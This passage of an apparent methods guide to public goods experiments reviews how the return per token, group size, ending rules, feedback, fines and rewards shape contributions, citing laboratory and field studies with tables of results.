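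The weight she needs to put on others' earnings is the cost to her of contributing divided by the total benefit to them. It is 0.33 in the running example, so she would contribute if a dollar for someone else were worth at least 33 cents to her. At r = 3 she needs a weight of only 0.11. Since people differ in how much they care about others, average contributions should rise gradually with r.

Isaac and colleagues' results fit this well. Contributions averaged 18% where the required weight was 0.78, 26% where it was 0.26, and between 38% and 44% in each of the six conditions where it was 0.11 or less.

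However, the same number is also the grim trigger's minimum δ, and the amount each of the others must give for every token a player contributes to cover that player's cost. Isaac and colleagues used it in this last sense, to measure how easily an early contribution could pay off if others followed. They found that contributions were lower where the number was higher, but that doesn't show whether players cared about the others or hoped to influence them.

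Concern for others cannot explain all the results either. It implies that, at a fixed return, people should give at least as much in a larger group, because giving costs them the same and benefits more people. But at a return of 0.75, Nosenzo and colleagues found that people gave less in groups of eight than in pairs.

An experimenter can separate the cost of contributing from its benefit by setting two returns, one for the contributor and one for everyone else, as Goeree, Holt and Laury did. In the ordinary game, the closest substitute is to add players while holding the return fixed, which raises the total benefit without changing the cost. Adding players increased contributions at a return of 0.3 in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment and in Isaac and colleagues' larger groups, and the cost of contributing cannot explain those increases.

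#### Beliefs about the others

A player may also give more at a higher r because she expects the others to give more. Gächter and Marino Fages could check this because their table of responses shows what a person would give with the others' contributions held fixed. In their first study, 81% of participants were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 5% were free riders. These shares hardly varied with group size or return. Gächter and Marino Fages concluded that people give more at a higher return mainly because they expect more from others.

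Their numbers support a weaker version of this conclusion. In the first study, doubling the return in groups of three raised the average guess by 0.6 tokens and the average contribution by 1.0. Even if everyone had matched the expected increase token for token, 0.4 tokens of the increase in contributions would remain unexplained. In the second study, the increases were almost equal, at about 0.9 tokens each.

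Gächter and Marino Fages paid people for their tables of responses in two ways. With the standard method, doubling the return also raised by about half a token what people in groups of three would give at a fixed level of others' contributions. With the other method, which keeps the incentive the same in every group size, doubling the return did not raise this amount. So preferences may have changed a little too. The guesses about others' contributions are also hard to interpret, because someone who decides to give more for another reason may assume that others will too.

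Participants' beliefs about each other would explain why Struwe and colleagues found that a higher return had no effect on giving. Participants gave more when they expected others to give more, but the higher return did not change those expectations.

#### Confusion

Some participants may give because they misunderstand the game. They might still give more when r is higher, either because they see the multiplication factor as the return on an investment or because they are less careful when a mistake costs less. With a return of 0.75 per token, a token given by mistake costs a quarter of its value, compared with 70% at a return of 0.3. If confused people gave random amounts, r would not affect how much they gave.

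In the earliest experiment of this type, by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, the effect of r did not shrink with experience, as it should have if confusion were the main cause. In groups of four, newcomers gave 27% at a return of 0.3 and 65% at 0.75, while people who had played before gave 12% and 50%. Experience lowered both figures but left the gap at 38 percentage points. There were too few groups for a meaningful statistical test.

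Isaac and colleagues later gave some groups of ten a sheet stating which choices would produce the highest and lowest earnings for a player and for the group. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in groups without the sheet. Confusion may raise the overall level of contributions, but it does not seem to be the main reason they depend on r.

### Which parameter to hold fixed

In one experiment, reported in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues compared pairs with groups of five that had either the same factor or the same return. The pairs had a factor of 1.2 or 1.6, which meant a return of 0.6 or 0.8. The 390 participants played an all-or-nothing game for 31 rounds.

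The larger groups cooperated less when r was fixed. When the return per person (r divided by group size) was fixed instead, they cooperated more at a return of 0.6 and about the same at 0.8. Much of the disagreement about group size therefore comes from whether experimenters fix r or the return per person.

A benefit that people divide among themselves calls for a fixed r. Contributions should then fall as the group grows from two to about ten, and change less after that. A benefit that newcomers don't reduce for others calls for a fixed return. In that case, contributions will probably rise as the group grows if the return is around 0.3, but may stay the same or fall if it is 0.75.

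If the real good could be of either kind, it is better to run both versions. Enlarging the running example from four players to eight takes three conditions:

| Players | r | Return | Cost of giving one unit | Total benefit to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Comparing the group of four with each group of eight shows the effect of each kind of enlargement. The two groups of eight differ only in r.

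A designer studying the effect of r should keep N fixed and choose values of r low enough that contributions can still respond. With three players, most of the change in contributions occurs between r = 1.1 and about 1.9. With four, comparing 1.2 with 2 is likely to show a larger effect than comparing 2 with 3. A designer testing a different influence, such as communication, would do better with an r at which contributions can either rise or fall.

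A higher r also lets participants earn more, which experimenters need to account for. Nosenzo and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate so that a participant who kept every token earned the same number of pounds at both returns. Struwe and colleagues' half endowment instead equalised what players could earn from full cooperation, and a single adjustment cannot equalise both amounts.

A designer should also count groups rather than decisions when planning the size of an experiment, because people who play together influence one another. Carpenter's experiment produced 2,100 decisions by 210 people, but Nosenzo and colleagues could count these as only 13 independent observations. With 13 observations, even an increase in contributions from 50% to 70% was not statistically significant.

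## Running repeated rounds with people and explaining the decline

People in public goods experiments usually start by giving about half of their endowments and give less as the rounds go on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, gathered data from 237 games with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round and then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, or about 22 points over ten rounds. Contributions seldom reach zero. Ambrus and Pathak cite earlier experiments in which 70–75% of players gave nothing in the last round and the rest gave something.

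An explanation has to cover both why contributions start high and why they fall. Self-interested players who know which round is the last would give nothing from the start, and people who simply like giving would have no reason to stop.

### Design choices that affect the decline

Besides r and N, an experimenter has to decide who plays with whom, what players see after each round and how the game ends.

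Groups can stay together for the whole game or change every round. Players in a fixed group can reward or punish one another through their later contributions, and experimenters reshuffle groups to remove that motive. This works only partly in a small session, because players can meet again. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, reshuffled groups of four in sessions of about 24 people. A player had a 72% chance of meeting any given participant again in the last nine of ten rounds, although the two could not recognise each other. A session with groups of four needs at least 32 people to ensure that no two players meet twice in ten rounds.

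After each round, players may see nothing, their own earnings, the group's average contribution, each member's contribution, or each member's earnings as well. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally fall faster when players see what the others earned. A player who fully understood the game could work out those earnings from the contributions, so the extra information should make no difference to her.

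The experimenter can announce the number of rounds or let a random draw after each round decide whether the game continues. Participants should see the draw, so that they believe the stated probability. A random ending makes the length of a session hard to plan. At a continuation probability of 5/6, about one group in nine plays more than 12 rounds. Running several shorter games in one session, with new groups each time, makes the total length more predictable.

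### Does an uncertain ending keep contributions up?

Anderson and colleagues compared their die-roll game, which had a 5/6 chance of another round, with games of exactly 6 or 11 rounds. Six is the expected length of the die-roll game. Each version had 15 fixed groups of four students, and the return per token was 0.5, as in the running example. The average share of endowments that students contributed was:

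| Round | 6 fixed rounds | 11 fixed rounds | Die roll | Groups left in the die-roll game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 51% | 52% | 15 |
| 2 | 57% | 50% | 59% | 14 |
| 3 | 48% | 49% | 58% | 13 |
| 4 | 53% | 46% | 55% | 10 |
| 5 | 39% | 45% | 37% | 6 |
| 6 | 22% | 41% | 44% | 5 |
| 7 | – | 41% | 48% | 5 |
| 8 | – | 33% | 47% | 5 |
| 9 | – | 28% | 49% | 4 |
| 10 | – | 21% | 54% | 4 |
| 11 | – | 10% | 53% | 3 |

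The ending rule made no significant difference in the first five rounds. After that, contributions collapsed in the fixed-length games as the last round approached, but not in the die-roll game. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the dip in round 5 of the die-roll game came from players who expected about six rounds and thought the end was near. Only six groups were left, so the dip could also be due to chance.

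The late-round figures for the die-roll game come from very few groups, which might have been unusually cooperative. Anderson and colleagues checked this by comparing the five groups that lasted at least seven rounds with the ten that did not. The longer-lasting groups had not given more in the early rounds, and in round 3 they had given less. In their last three rounds they gave 46%, compared with 20% in the last three rounds of the 11-round game.

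Two other experiments made the same comparison with different designs. Lugovskyy and colleagues had each participant play 15 games, and Tan and Wei (2014) had each play two.

| | Anderson and colleagues | Lugovskyy and colleagues | Tan and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4 | 2 or 4 | 5 |
| Fixed number of rounds | 6 or 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of another round in the uncertain version | 5/6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
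| Late rounds | Higher with an uncertain ending | Higher with an uncertain ending | Steep drop only with a fixed ending |
| Average over all rounds | Higher with an uncertain ending (54% against 41%) | No consistent difference | No significant difference |

In all three experiments, a known last round lowered contributions near the end. The results differ on the average contribution over the whole game, although Lugovskyy and colleagues found a higher average with an uncertain ending in the version closest to Anderson and colleagues' design, which had groups of four.

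Part of the disagreement may come from how Anderson and colleagues calculated their average. Nine of their 15 die-roll groups had finished by the end of round 4, so their average of 54% comes largely from early rounds, when contributions are high under any rule. Experience does not seem to explain the disagreement. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, an uncertain ending matters more once people have played several games, but in the public goods experiments the clearest overall difference came from participants who played only one game.

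### Why contributions stay far below the full amount

In the die-roll game, the continuation probability of 5/6 was far above 1/3, the threshold at which full contribution becomes an equilibrium with these payoffs. Players still gave only a little more than half. Universal free riding is also an equilibrium, and players who have just met cannot know which to expect.

A probability of 5/6 is just above 0.8, the point at which contributing becomes risk dominant in the running example. In *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, Kawamura and Tse (2021) used the same payoffs in an all-or-nothing game, with continuation probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Full contribution was an equilibrium at all four, but contributing was risk dominant only at 0.8 and 0.9. Participants who scored well on a reasoning test cooperated more than the others when contributing was risk dominant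 and less when it was not. So the people best able to work out the incentives seem to have responded to the risk of contributing alone.

Anderson and colleagues' participants also showed little sign of carrying out the threat on which the equilibrium depends. In the fixed-length games, a player gave 0.3 to 0.5 of a token more for each extra token that the others had given on average in the previous round. In the die-roll game, the estimate was 0.1 or less and not significantly different from zero, though it is imprecise because most groups played only a few rounds. If players don't react to what others gave, a free rider loses nothing in later rounds. The uncertain ending seems to have prevented contributions from collapsing without leading players to enforce full contribution.

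### Conditional cooperators who give less than others

Fischbacher and Gächter looked for conditional cooperators among 140 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Each student filled in the same kind of table as in Gächter and Marino Fages' experiment, stating how much she would give for each average contribution by the other three. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to give what her table specified, so the students had reason to answer honestly.

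By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders, who entered zero everywhere. Another 12% gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern. Only 13 of the 140 matched the others' contributions exactly. On average, students offered about one token plus 0.43 of a token for each token the others gave, or about 5 tokens when the others gave 10.

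This shortfall is enough to cause a decline without any free riders. Suppose everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at 10 tokens, it falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, and is below 4 by round ten.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds in reshuffled groups and guessed each time what the others would give. In half of the sessions, they played these rounds before filling in the table, and the order did not significantly affect their answers. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. Students revised their guesses slowly, putting somewhat more weight on their previous guess than on the contributions they had just seen.

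Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to find out which part of this process caused the fall. When simulated players revised their beliefs as the students did but contributed exactly what they expected others to, contributions stayed near 8 tokens. When the players partly followed the students' tables, as the students had, contributions fell much as in the experiment. When all the players were identical, average conditional cooperators, the decline was nearly the same, except that it levelled off towards the end. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it.

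The close fit is limited evidence for the simulation, because its weights were estimated from the same ten rounds. The students also gave more than their tables implied, especially in the first five rounds, so something the tables didn't capture was raising early contributions.

It is also hard to establish that falling expectations cause falling contributions. Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, tested which of the two changes first and found that they fall together. A player may give less because she expects less from the others, or she may plan to give less and assume the others will do the same. Smith also found, in data from several experiments, that differences between players' contributions help predict how the average will change. This suggests a larger role for differences between people than Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations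 do.

Better evidence for conditional cooperation comes from experiments that change who plays with whom. Kamei and Putterman's *Play it Again* describes studies in which researchers secretly grouped players by how much they gave. High contributors kept giving much longer in these groups than in mixed ones, which suggests that they usually cut back because others do not reciprocate.

Burton-Chellew and West warn that grouping can also change which choice earns more. If a player who gives more is placed with more generous partners, her own earnings may rise, and she may keep giving for that reason alone. An experimenter can reduce this problem by sorting people once, based on an earlier task, instead of after every round.

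### Selfish players who contribute to influence others

Selfish players can gain by contributing if enough rounds remain for reciprocators to respond. Ambrus and Pathak, who developed this explanation, tested it with a series of ten-round games. After each game, the group had a 25% chance of staying together for another ten rounds; otherwise it broke up. This let them restart groups unexpectedly more than once and observe people who already knew one another's habits.

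Before a restarted game, 69% of participants predicted that nobody would contribute in round ten. All of these people contributed in round one, giving more than half of their endowments on average. A failure to foresee how the game would end evidently does not explain their contributions.

In restarted games, a player gave 0.73 of a token more in the second round for each extra token that the others had given on average in the first. Suppose all four players in the running example respond at this rate, and one of them gives an extra token once. The other three together give 0.73 more in the next round, which brings her about 0.37 of a token. In the round after that, they respond to one another's increases, which brings her another 0.18. The total of 0.54 just exceeds her cost of 0.5, so she gains overall from giving an extra token if at least two more rounds follow.

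The explanation implies that selfish players stop contributing before reciprocal ones. To identify the two types independently, Ambrus and Pathak had participants play gift-giving games first. On average, players who were selfish in those games stopped contributing between rounds 5 and 6, and reciprocal players stopped between rounds 7 and 8.

Anderson and colleagues' fixed-length games differed only in the number of rounds. In round 6, students who were in their last round gave 22%, while students with five more rounds to play gave 41%. Both groups had the same amount of experience, so the difference must come from the number of rounds remaining.

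The number of remaining rounds explains only part of the decline, because experience also lowered contributions. In the last three rounds, students gave 38% in the 6-round game and 20% in the 11-round game, where they had already played five more rounds. During those extra rounds, they may have lost trust in the others or learned that free riding pays.

Contributions also decline when groups change every round, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, although a player then has only a small chance of meeting the people she influences again and benefiting from them. Fischbacher and Gächter mention this chance as a possible reason why students gave more in the early rounds than their tables implied.

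### Players learning what pays

Burton-Chellew and West argue that many players contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, then give less as they learn that keeping tokens earns more. They call such players confused learners.

A player can learn this from her own earnings only if her contribution visibly affects them. In the running example, giving everything costs her 0.5, but what the other three do can change her earnings by 1.5. Her own choice therefore accounts for only a quarter of the range of possible earnings. In general, this share is

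(1 − r/N) / [(1 − r/N) + (N − 1) × r/N]

It shrinks when the group or the return per token grows. If players learn from earnings, contributions should then fall more slowly.

To observe this kind of learning without any social motive, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people put coins into a "black box". They told players that the amount it returned depended partly on their own input and partly on chance. It was actually a public goods game, and the chance component was what the other participants put in. With three players and a return of 0.4, each player's choice accounted for 43% of the range of possible payoffs, and contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When the choice accounted for only 11% or 12%, because the return was 0.8 or the group had 12 members, contributions were still just above 50% at the end.

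In the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence over their own earnings. This influence predicted the rate of decline better than several measures based on fairness or on the benefit to the group. Nosenzo and colleagues found the opposite pattern at a return of 0.75. Contributions fell faster in groups of eight than in pairs, even though a player's choice accounts for less than 5% of the range of their possible earnings in a group of eight and 25% in a pair.

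Confusion could also explain behaviour in games where the return is above 1, so giving everything is best for both the player and the group. In ten such games, people initially gave only 66% on average. Someone who understood the payoffs and wanted either money for herself or benefits for others would have given everything. Contributions then tended to rise faster where players had more influence over their earnings.

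In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated two kinds of information that players normally receive together. They had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with r = 1.6.

| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round | Groups with a significant decline |
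|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 points | 24% |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points | 36% |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points | 65% |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players were shown their own earnings as well as what the others gave. A player who understands the game can calculate her earnings from the contributions, so seeing her earnings should not change what she gives. The faster fall is therefore the strongest evidence that learning from earnings contributes to the decline.

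The experiment is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. Contributions did not fall significantly faster in groups that saw what the others gave than in groups that saw nothing, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the results are compatible with an effect of about two points per round. A figure on the screen might also make a contributor more aware of how little her partners gave.

Before the game, each participant played one round with three computers that chose at random. No other person could benefit, yet 82% of participants contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. With people, first-round contributions were only slightly higher, at about 47%. After the nine rounds, contributions to the computers had fallen to between 27% and 35%, even though participants had no reason to change what they expected the computers to contribute.

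When asked about their motives with human partners, 54% of participants chose making as much money as possible for themselves. Another 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, 12% chose helping the group at their own expense, and 6% chose earning more than others.

#### How many players misunderstand the game?

Fischbacher and Gächter started their experiment only after every student had answered ten control questions correctly, and they assumed that the students then understood the game. Wang and colleagues used a similar quiz in 2024, reported that only 2.5–4% of participants misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation.

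Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments still answered a different question wrongly after passing the quiz. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's version, the question is whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider the others' contributions. She should not, because keeping everything always earns her the most, but only 25% of the Lausanne participants knew this. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues could not show that better instructions had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with fewer control questions.

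A person can calculate payoffs correctly in a quiz without noticing that one choice is always best, so an experimenter should ask about both. A wrong answer about the best choice does not prove that someone contributes by mistake, since she may be thinking about what is fair or how others would react in later rounds.

### The restart effect

If an experimenter unexpectedly announces more rounds after the last one, contributions usually jump and then decline again. James Andreoni first reported this restart effect in 1988. As is typical, contributions in the three ordinary treatments in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* started just below half, fell over ten rounds and were higher in round 11 than in round 10.

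Fischbacher and Gächter argue that learning alone cannot explain the jump, because players who had learned that giving loses money would have no reason to start again. Ambrus and Pathak argue that the announcement gives selfish players more rounds in which to influence reciprocators, so contributing pays again, and that reciprocators expect this and give more too.

A restart could also lead players to try giving again if they have learned only imperfectly, noticing just that giving seemed to go badly. Burton-Chellew and West point out that experienced players may not recognise the game as the same one, or may suspect that something has changed. This would explain a small, brief jump in giving better than it would explain a return to the original level.

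Tan and Wei's experiment helps separate these explanations. When each round had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, an unexpected restart did not raise contributions. Ambrus and Pathak's explanation predicts this, because a restart does not change the expected number of remaining rounds in such a game. The wish for a fresh start could raise contributions under either ending rule. But contributions had not dropped steeply before the restart, so they had less room to recover.

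Kamei and Putterman found that people can also learn to contribute more. Their participants chose partners for two-person games and played four games of ten rounds, starting each with a clean record. When the gains from cooperation were high and players could see one another's full records, cooperation grew from one game to the next. It also appeared to break down earlier in the later games. Players seem to have learned that an early reputation is valuable and that others will stop cooperating near the end.

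A recent field study found restart effects that are hard to explain by learning or by the approach of a last round. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually five people, repaid a joint loan in monthly instalments, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid on time fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points per month and rose by 4.2 points when the new loan began. After each restart, the decline was faster than before.

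The lender set no limit on the number of loans, and most groups kept the same members, so they had little new to learn about the rules or one another. In interviews, borrowers described members becoming "lethargic" and "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues concluded that motivation fades and a restart temporarily renews it.

The result may not carry over to the linear game. A borrower can gain by repaying if her payment secures the next loan for the group, whereas contributing in the linear game always lowers a player's own payoff in the current round. The lender's staff also reminded borrowers of their responsibilities before each new loan, so the reminders may have caused part of the rebound.

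Because of the restart effect, if contributions rise after an experimenter pauses the game to introduce a new rule, the pause alone may be responsible. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* therefore includes a control group that stops after ten rounds and then resumes without further instructions.

### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to certain changes in the design:

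| Change in the design | If conditional cooperators give less than others | If selfish players contribute to influence others | If players learn what pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the same round in a short and a long game | Little difference | More giving when more rounds remain | Little difference |
| Show the others' contributions but hide players' own earnings | Same decline | Same decline | Slower decline |
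| Reshuffle groups every round | Decline continues | Little giving from the start | Decline continues |
| Replace the other players with computers that choose at random | No giving | No giving | Giving at first, less with experience |
| Put high contributors together without telling them | Giving lasts longer | Giving lasts until near the end | Little change, unless sorting makes giving pay |
| Raise the return per token above 1 | Full contributions at once | Full contributions at once | Partial contributions that rise |

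The results above support different explanations for the decline. Students gave more in the same round when more rounds remained, as they would if they hoped to influence others. The effect of displaying earnings and people's contributions when playing with computers suggest learning, while the results from groups of high contributors suggest conditional cooperation. Several causes probably contribute in most experiments, and their importance depends on the design. In a short game with fixed groups and thorough instructions, the approaching end probably matters most. Learning should matter more when instructions are brief and players see their earnings after each round.

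The easiest of these tests is a single round with computer players, played without feedback before the main game. It shows how much people give when nobody else can benefit. Varying the number of announced rounds requires additional groups but leaves the ordinary game unchanged.

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to players giving less than they expect others to give. Asking players every round what they expect shows whether they do this. Burton-Chellew and Guérin chose not to ask, because the question might lead people to think about their partners when they otherwise would not. An experimenter can check whether the question affects contributions by asking only half of the groups and comparing their contributions with those of the other groups.

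## Adding punishment, rewards or smaller side games

In the plain game, a player can respond to a free rider only by withholding her own contribution, which also hurts everyone who contributed. With fines, rewards or side games, she can respond to the free rider without hurting the contributors. To use them, players need to know what each person gave, not just the total.

### How large a fine has to be

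Anna gains 0.5 by keeping her unit while Ben, Clara and Dan contribute theirs. If the others can then take more than 0.5 from her, she does better to contribute, even in a one-shot game. In general, a fine deters a self-interested player if it exceeds 1 − r/N for each token she withholds. This threshold is 0.6 in the usual laboratory game with four players and a factor of 1.6, and 0.95 with 40 players and a factor of 2.

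If free riders sometimes escape notice, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed this amount. With a 10% chance of detection, Anna's fine would have to be more than 5 units, twice the most she can earn in a round. According to *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026), most experiments have studied the chance of detection and the size of the fine separately.

### Who pays for the fine

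Fining someone usually costs the punisher too. In many experiments, a player spends one token for every three she takes from the person she punishes. At that rate, fining Anna 0.5 costs the punisher about 0.17.

In a single round, a self-interested player would never pay to fine Anna, so she has no reason to fear a fine. By backward induction, the same is true of a game with a known last round. Even when a fine would make Anna contribute in future, Ben, Clara and Dan would each prefer that one of the others paid for it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models it using three types of player: defectors, contributors who never punish, and contributors who also pay to fine every defector in their group. The contributors who never punish get the same share of the pool as the punishers but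 avoid the cost of fining.

Repetition can make punishing worthwhile. If Ben pays for a whole fine and it leads Anna to contribute in the next round when she otherwise would not have, he receives 0.5 from her contribution, three times what the fine cost him. He therefore gains if δ is more than 1/3, though he would gain more if Clara paid for the fine.

The group can also make the other players share the cost of fining a free rider. Suppose Ben, Clara and Dan must each pay a third of the cost of fining Anna, and all four players stop contributing for good if the fine falls short. Each share is only 0.06 of a unit, while each player would lose 1 unit per round if cooperation ended. A δ of about 0.05 is then enough to sustain full contribution, compared with 1/3 in the plain game, because the fine deters free riding and the threat to stop contributing only has to make players pay their small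 shares.

Nobody receives the tokens that a fine takes away, so Anna's fine and its cost reduce the group's total by 0.67. Each later round in which the fine leads her to contribute adds 1. With a factor of 1.6, a fine that deters her equally well reduces the total by 0.8, including its cost, and each later contribution adds only 0.6, so she has to contribute in two rounds before the group recovers the loss. Fines are therefore more likely to raise the group's total in long games.

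### Contributions with and without fines

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would punish others at their own expense. They had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member. The students played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in either order. Some stayed in the same group, while others changed groups every round.

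In the rounds with fines, each student saw what the other three had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. The screen listed the other players in a new order each time, so nobody could follow one person's behaviour from round to round.

The average share of endowments that students contributed was:

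| Groups | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, with fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38% | 85% | 16% | 91% |
| Reshuffled every round | 19% | 58% | 10% | 62% |

Of the students in fixed groups, who played both with and without fines, 82.5% gave everything they had in the last round with fines, and 53% gave nothing in the last round without them.

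Some groups played without fines first, so the jump in their contributions when fines began could partly be a restart effect. But the restart effect usually fades, and their contributions kept rising. Groups that had fines from the start also contributed a lot.

Students in fixed groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost 68% of their earnings. This was far more than necessary to make free riding unprofitable. If the other three give everything, a free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than she would by giving everything too. Three points would take away about 13 tokens, and 6.8 points take away about 30. Students in fixed groups who received points for giving less than the full amount gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

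People also punished when they had nothing to gain from it, both in the last round and in additional sessions where no two students met twice. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes an experiment in which players learned about fines only after a delay, so a fine could not immediately influence anyone. They punished slightly more than usual. In a longer version of their study, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attribute such punishment to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine giving 16 francs and then meeting a group member who had given 2. Their median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

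### Whether fines pay for themselves

Higher contributions do not always leave a group better off, because fines destroy earnings. In Fehr and Gächter's first round, groups with fines earned about 40% less than groups without them. Fixed groups earned more with fines by the fourth round, and about 20% more by the tenth. In the reshuffled groups, fines took nine rounds to bring any gain.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) directly tested the effect of a longer game by putting 207 people into fixed groups of three and telling them they would play either 10 or 50 rounds (described in Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). The return per token was 0.5, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

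| | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fines on contributions, in tokens per round | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Effect of fines on earnings, in tokens per round | −4.7 | about +3 |

With three players and a return of 0.5, each player earns half a token more for every extra token that all of them give. The extra contributions were therefore worth 1.8 tokens per player in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. The difference between these gains and the change in earnings implies that punishment cost each player about 6.5 tokens per round in the short game but only about 2 in the long one. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter explains that free riders in the long game know that others will punish them, so punishment is rarely needed.

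In the first ten rounds, people who knew they had 50 rounds gave more and punished less severely than people who had only ten. Average earnings dropped sharply in the last of the 50 rounds.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that participants in this experiment can punish in only a limited set of ways. A wider choice matters if people who are fined want to retaliate. Participants also receive a new endowment each round. Outside the laboratory, a fine may leave someone with less to contribute next time, which would make the early losses last longer.

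### When players fine contributors

The main objection to fines is that people also use them against those who contribute. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without, with a per-person return of 0.4 per token contributed. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from the person fined, and nobody learned who had fined them.

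Herrmann and colleagues call a fine antisocial if its target gave at least as much as the punisher. Such fines were rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some other cities, students fined people who gave as much as they did, or more, as harshly as people who gave less. Average contributions in half of the cities were as follows:

| City | Tokens given without fines (out of 20) | Tokens given with fines |
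|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Players in Muscat and Boston contributed about the same without fines, but when fines were allowed, players in Boston contributed almost twice as much as those in Muscat. In five of the 16 cities, fines made no significant difference to contributions.

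The deterrence condition helps explain this. Anna's incentive to contribute depends on how much larger her fine would be if she withheld than if she contributed. In the running example, a fine of 0.6 for withholding is enough to deter her if contributors are not fined. If contributors are also fined 0.2 on average, she avoids only 0.4 by contributing, so free riding again gives her the higher payoff. In the experiment, low contributors in cities with more antisocial punishment increased their contributions less after being fined.

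Revenge seems to be one motive, since people fined contributors more if they had been fined themselves in the previous round. But not every fine that meets the definition is hostile. A student who gives 10 tokens and fines another who gave 10 may want both of them to give more.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they cannot show what causes the differences. But they are a good reason not to assume that a system of fines that worked in one place will work in another.

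### Rewards

Rewards can provide the same incentive as fines. If Ben, Clara and Dan each give Anna 0.2 only when she contributes, she gains 0.5 by withholding but loses 0.6 in rewards. However, players have to pay rewards in every round in which people contribute, whereas a threat of fines costs nothing if it works.

How rewards affect the group's earnings depends on how much the recipient gains compared with what the giver loses. In Sefton, Shupp and Walker's experiment (*The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, 2007), a reward was a transfer, so the recipient gained what the giver lost, whereas a fine cost both players money. Such transfers can increase the group's total earnings only by raising contributions to the pool.

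Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, used rewards that were worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Their 192 participants played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four with a factor of 1.6, without knowing how many rounds there would be. After each round, players in some groups could punish each other, some could reward, some could do both, and those in the control groups could do neither. Players could recognise each other between rounds.

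Contributions fell in the control groups and stayed high in all the others. Groups that could only reward contributed as much as groups that could only punish, but earned more. Groups that could do both also earned more than those that could only punish. Among the groups with both options, those that rewarded more earned more, and those that punished more earned less.

Rewards led to higher earnings partly because the design made each reward create extra income. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the most each kind of group could have earned, rewards and punishment did equally well. Their result therefore applies best where people can easily help one another, as when a colleague covers a shift.

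The effect of rewards also depends on lasting relationships. Rand and colleagues note that rewards had been largely ineffective in earlier experiments where players could not keep track of one another. In their own experiment, players could stop rewarding someone who didn't reward them, which reduces the second-order free-rider problem, where players leave the rewarding to others.

### A test of 360 versions of the game

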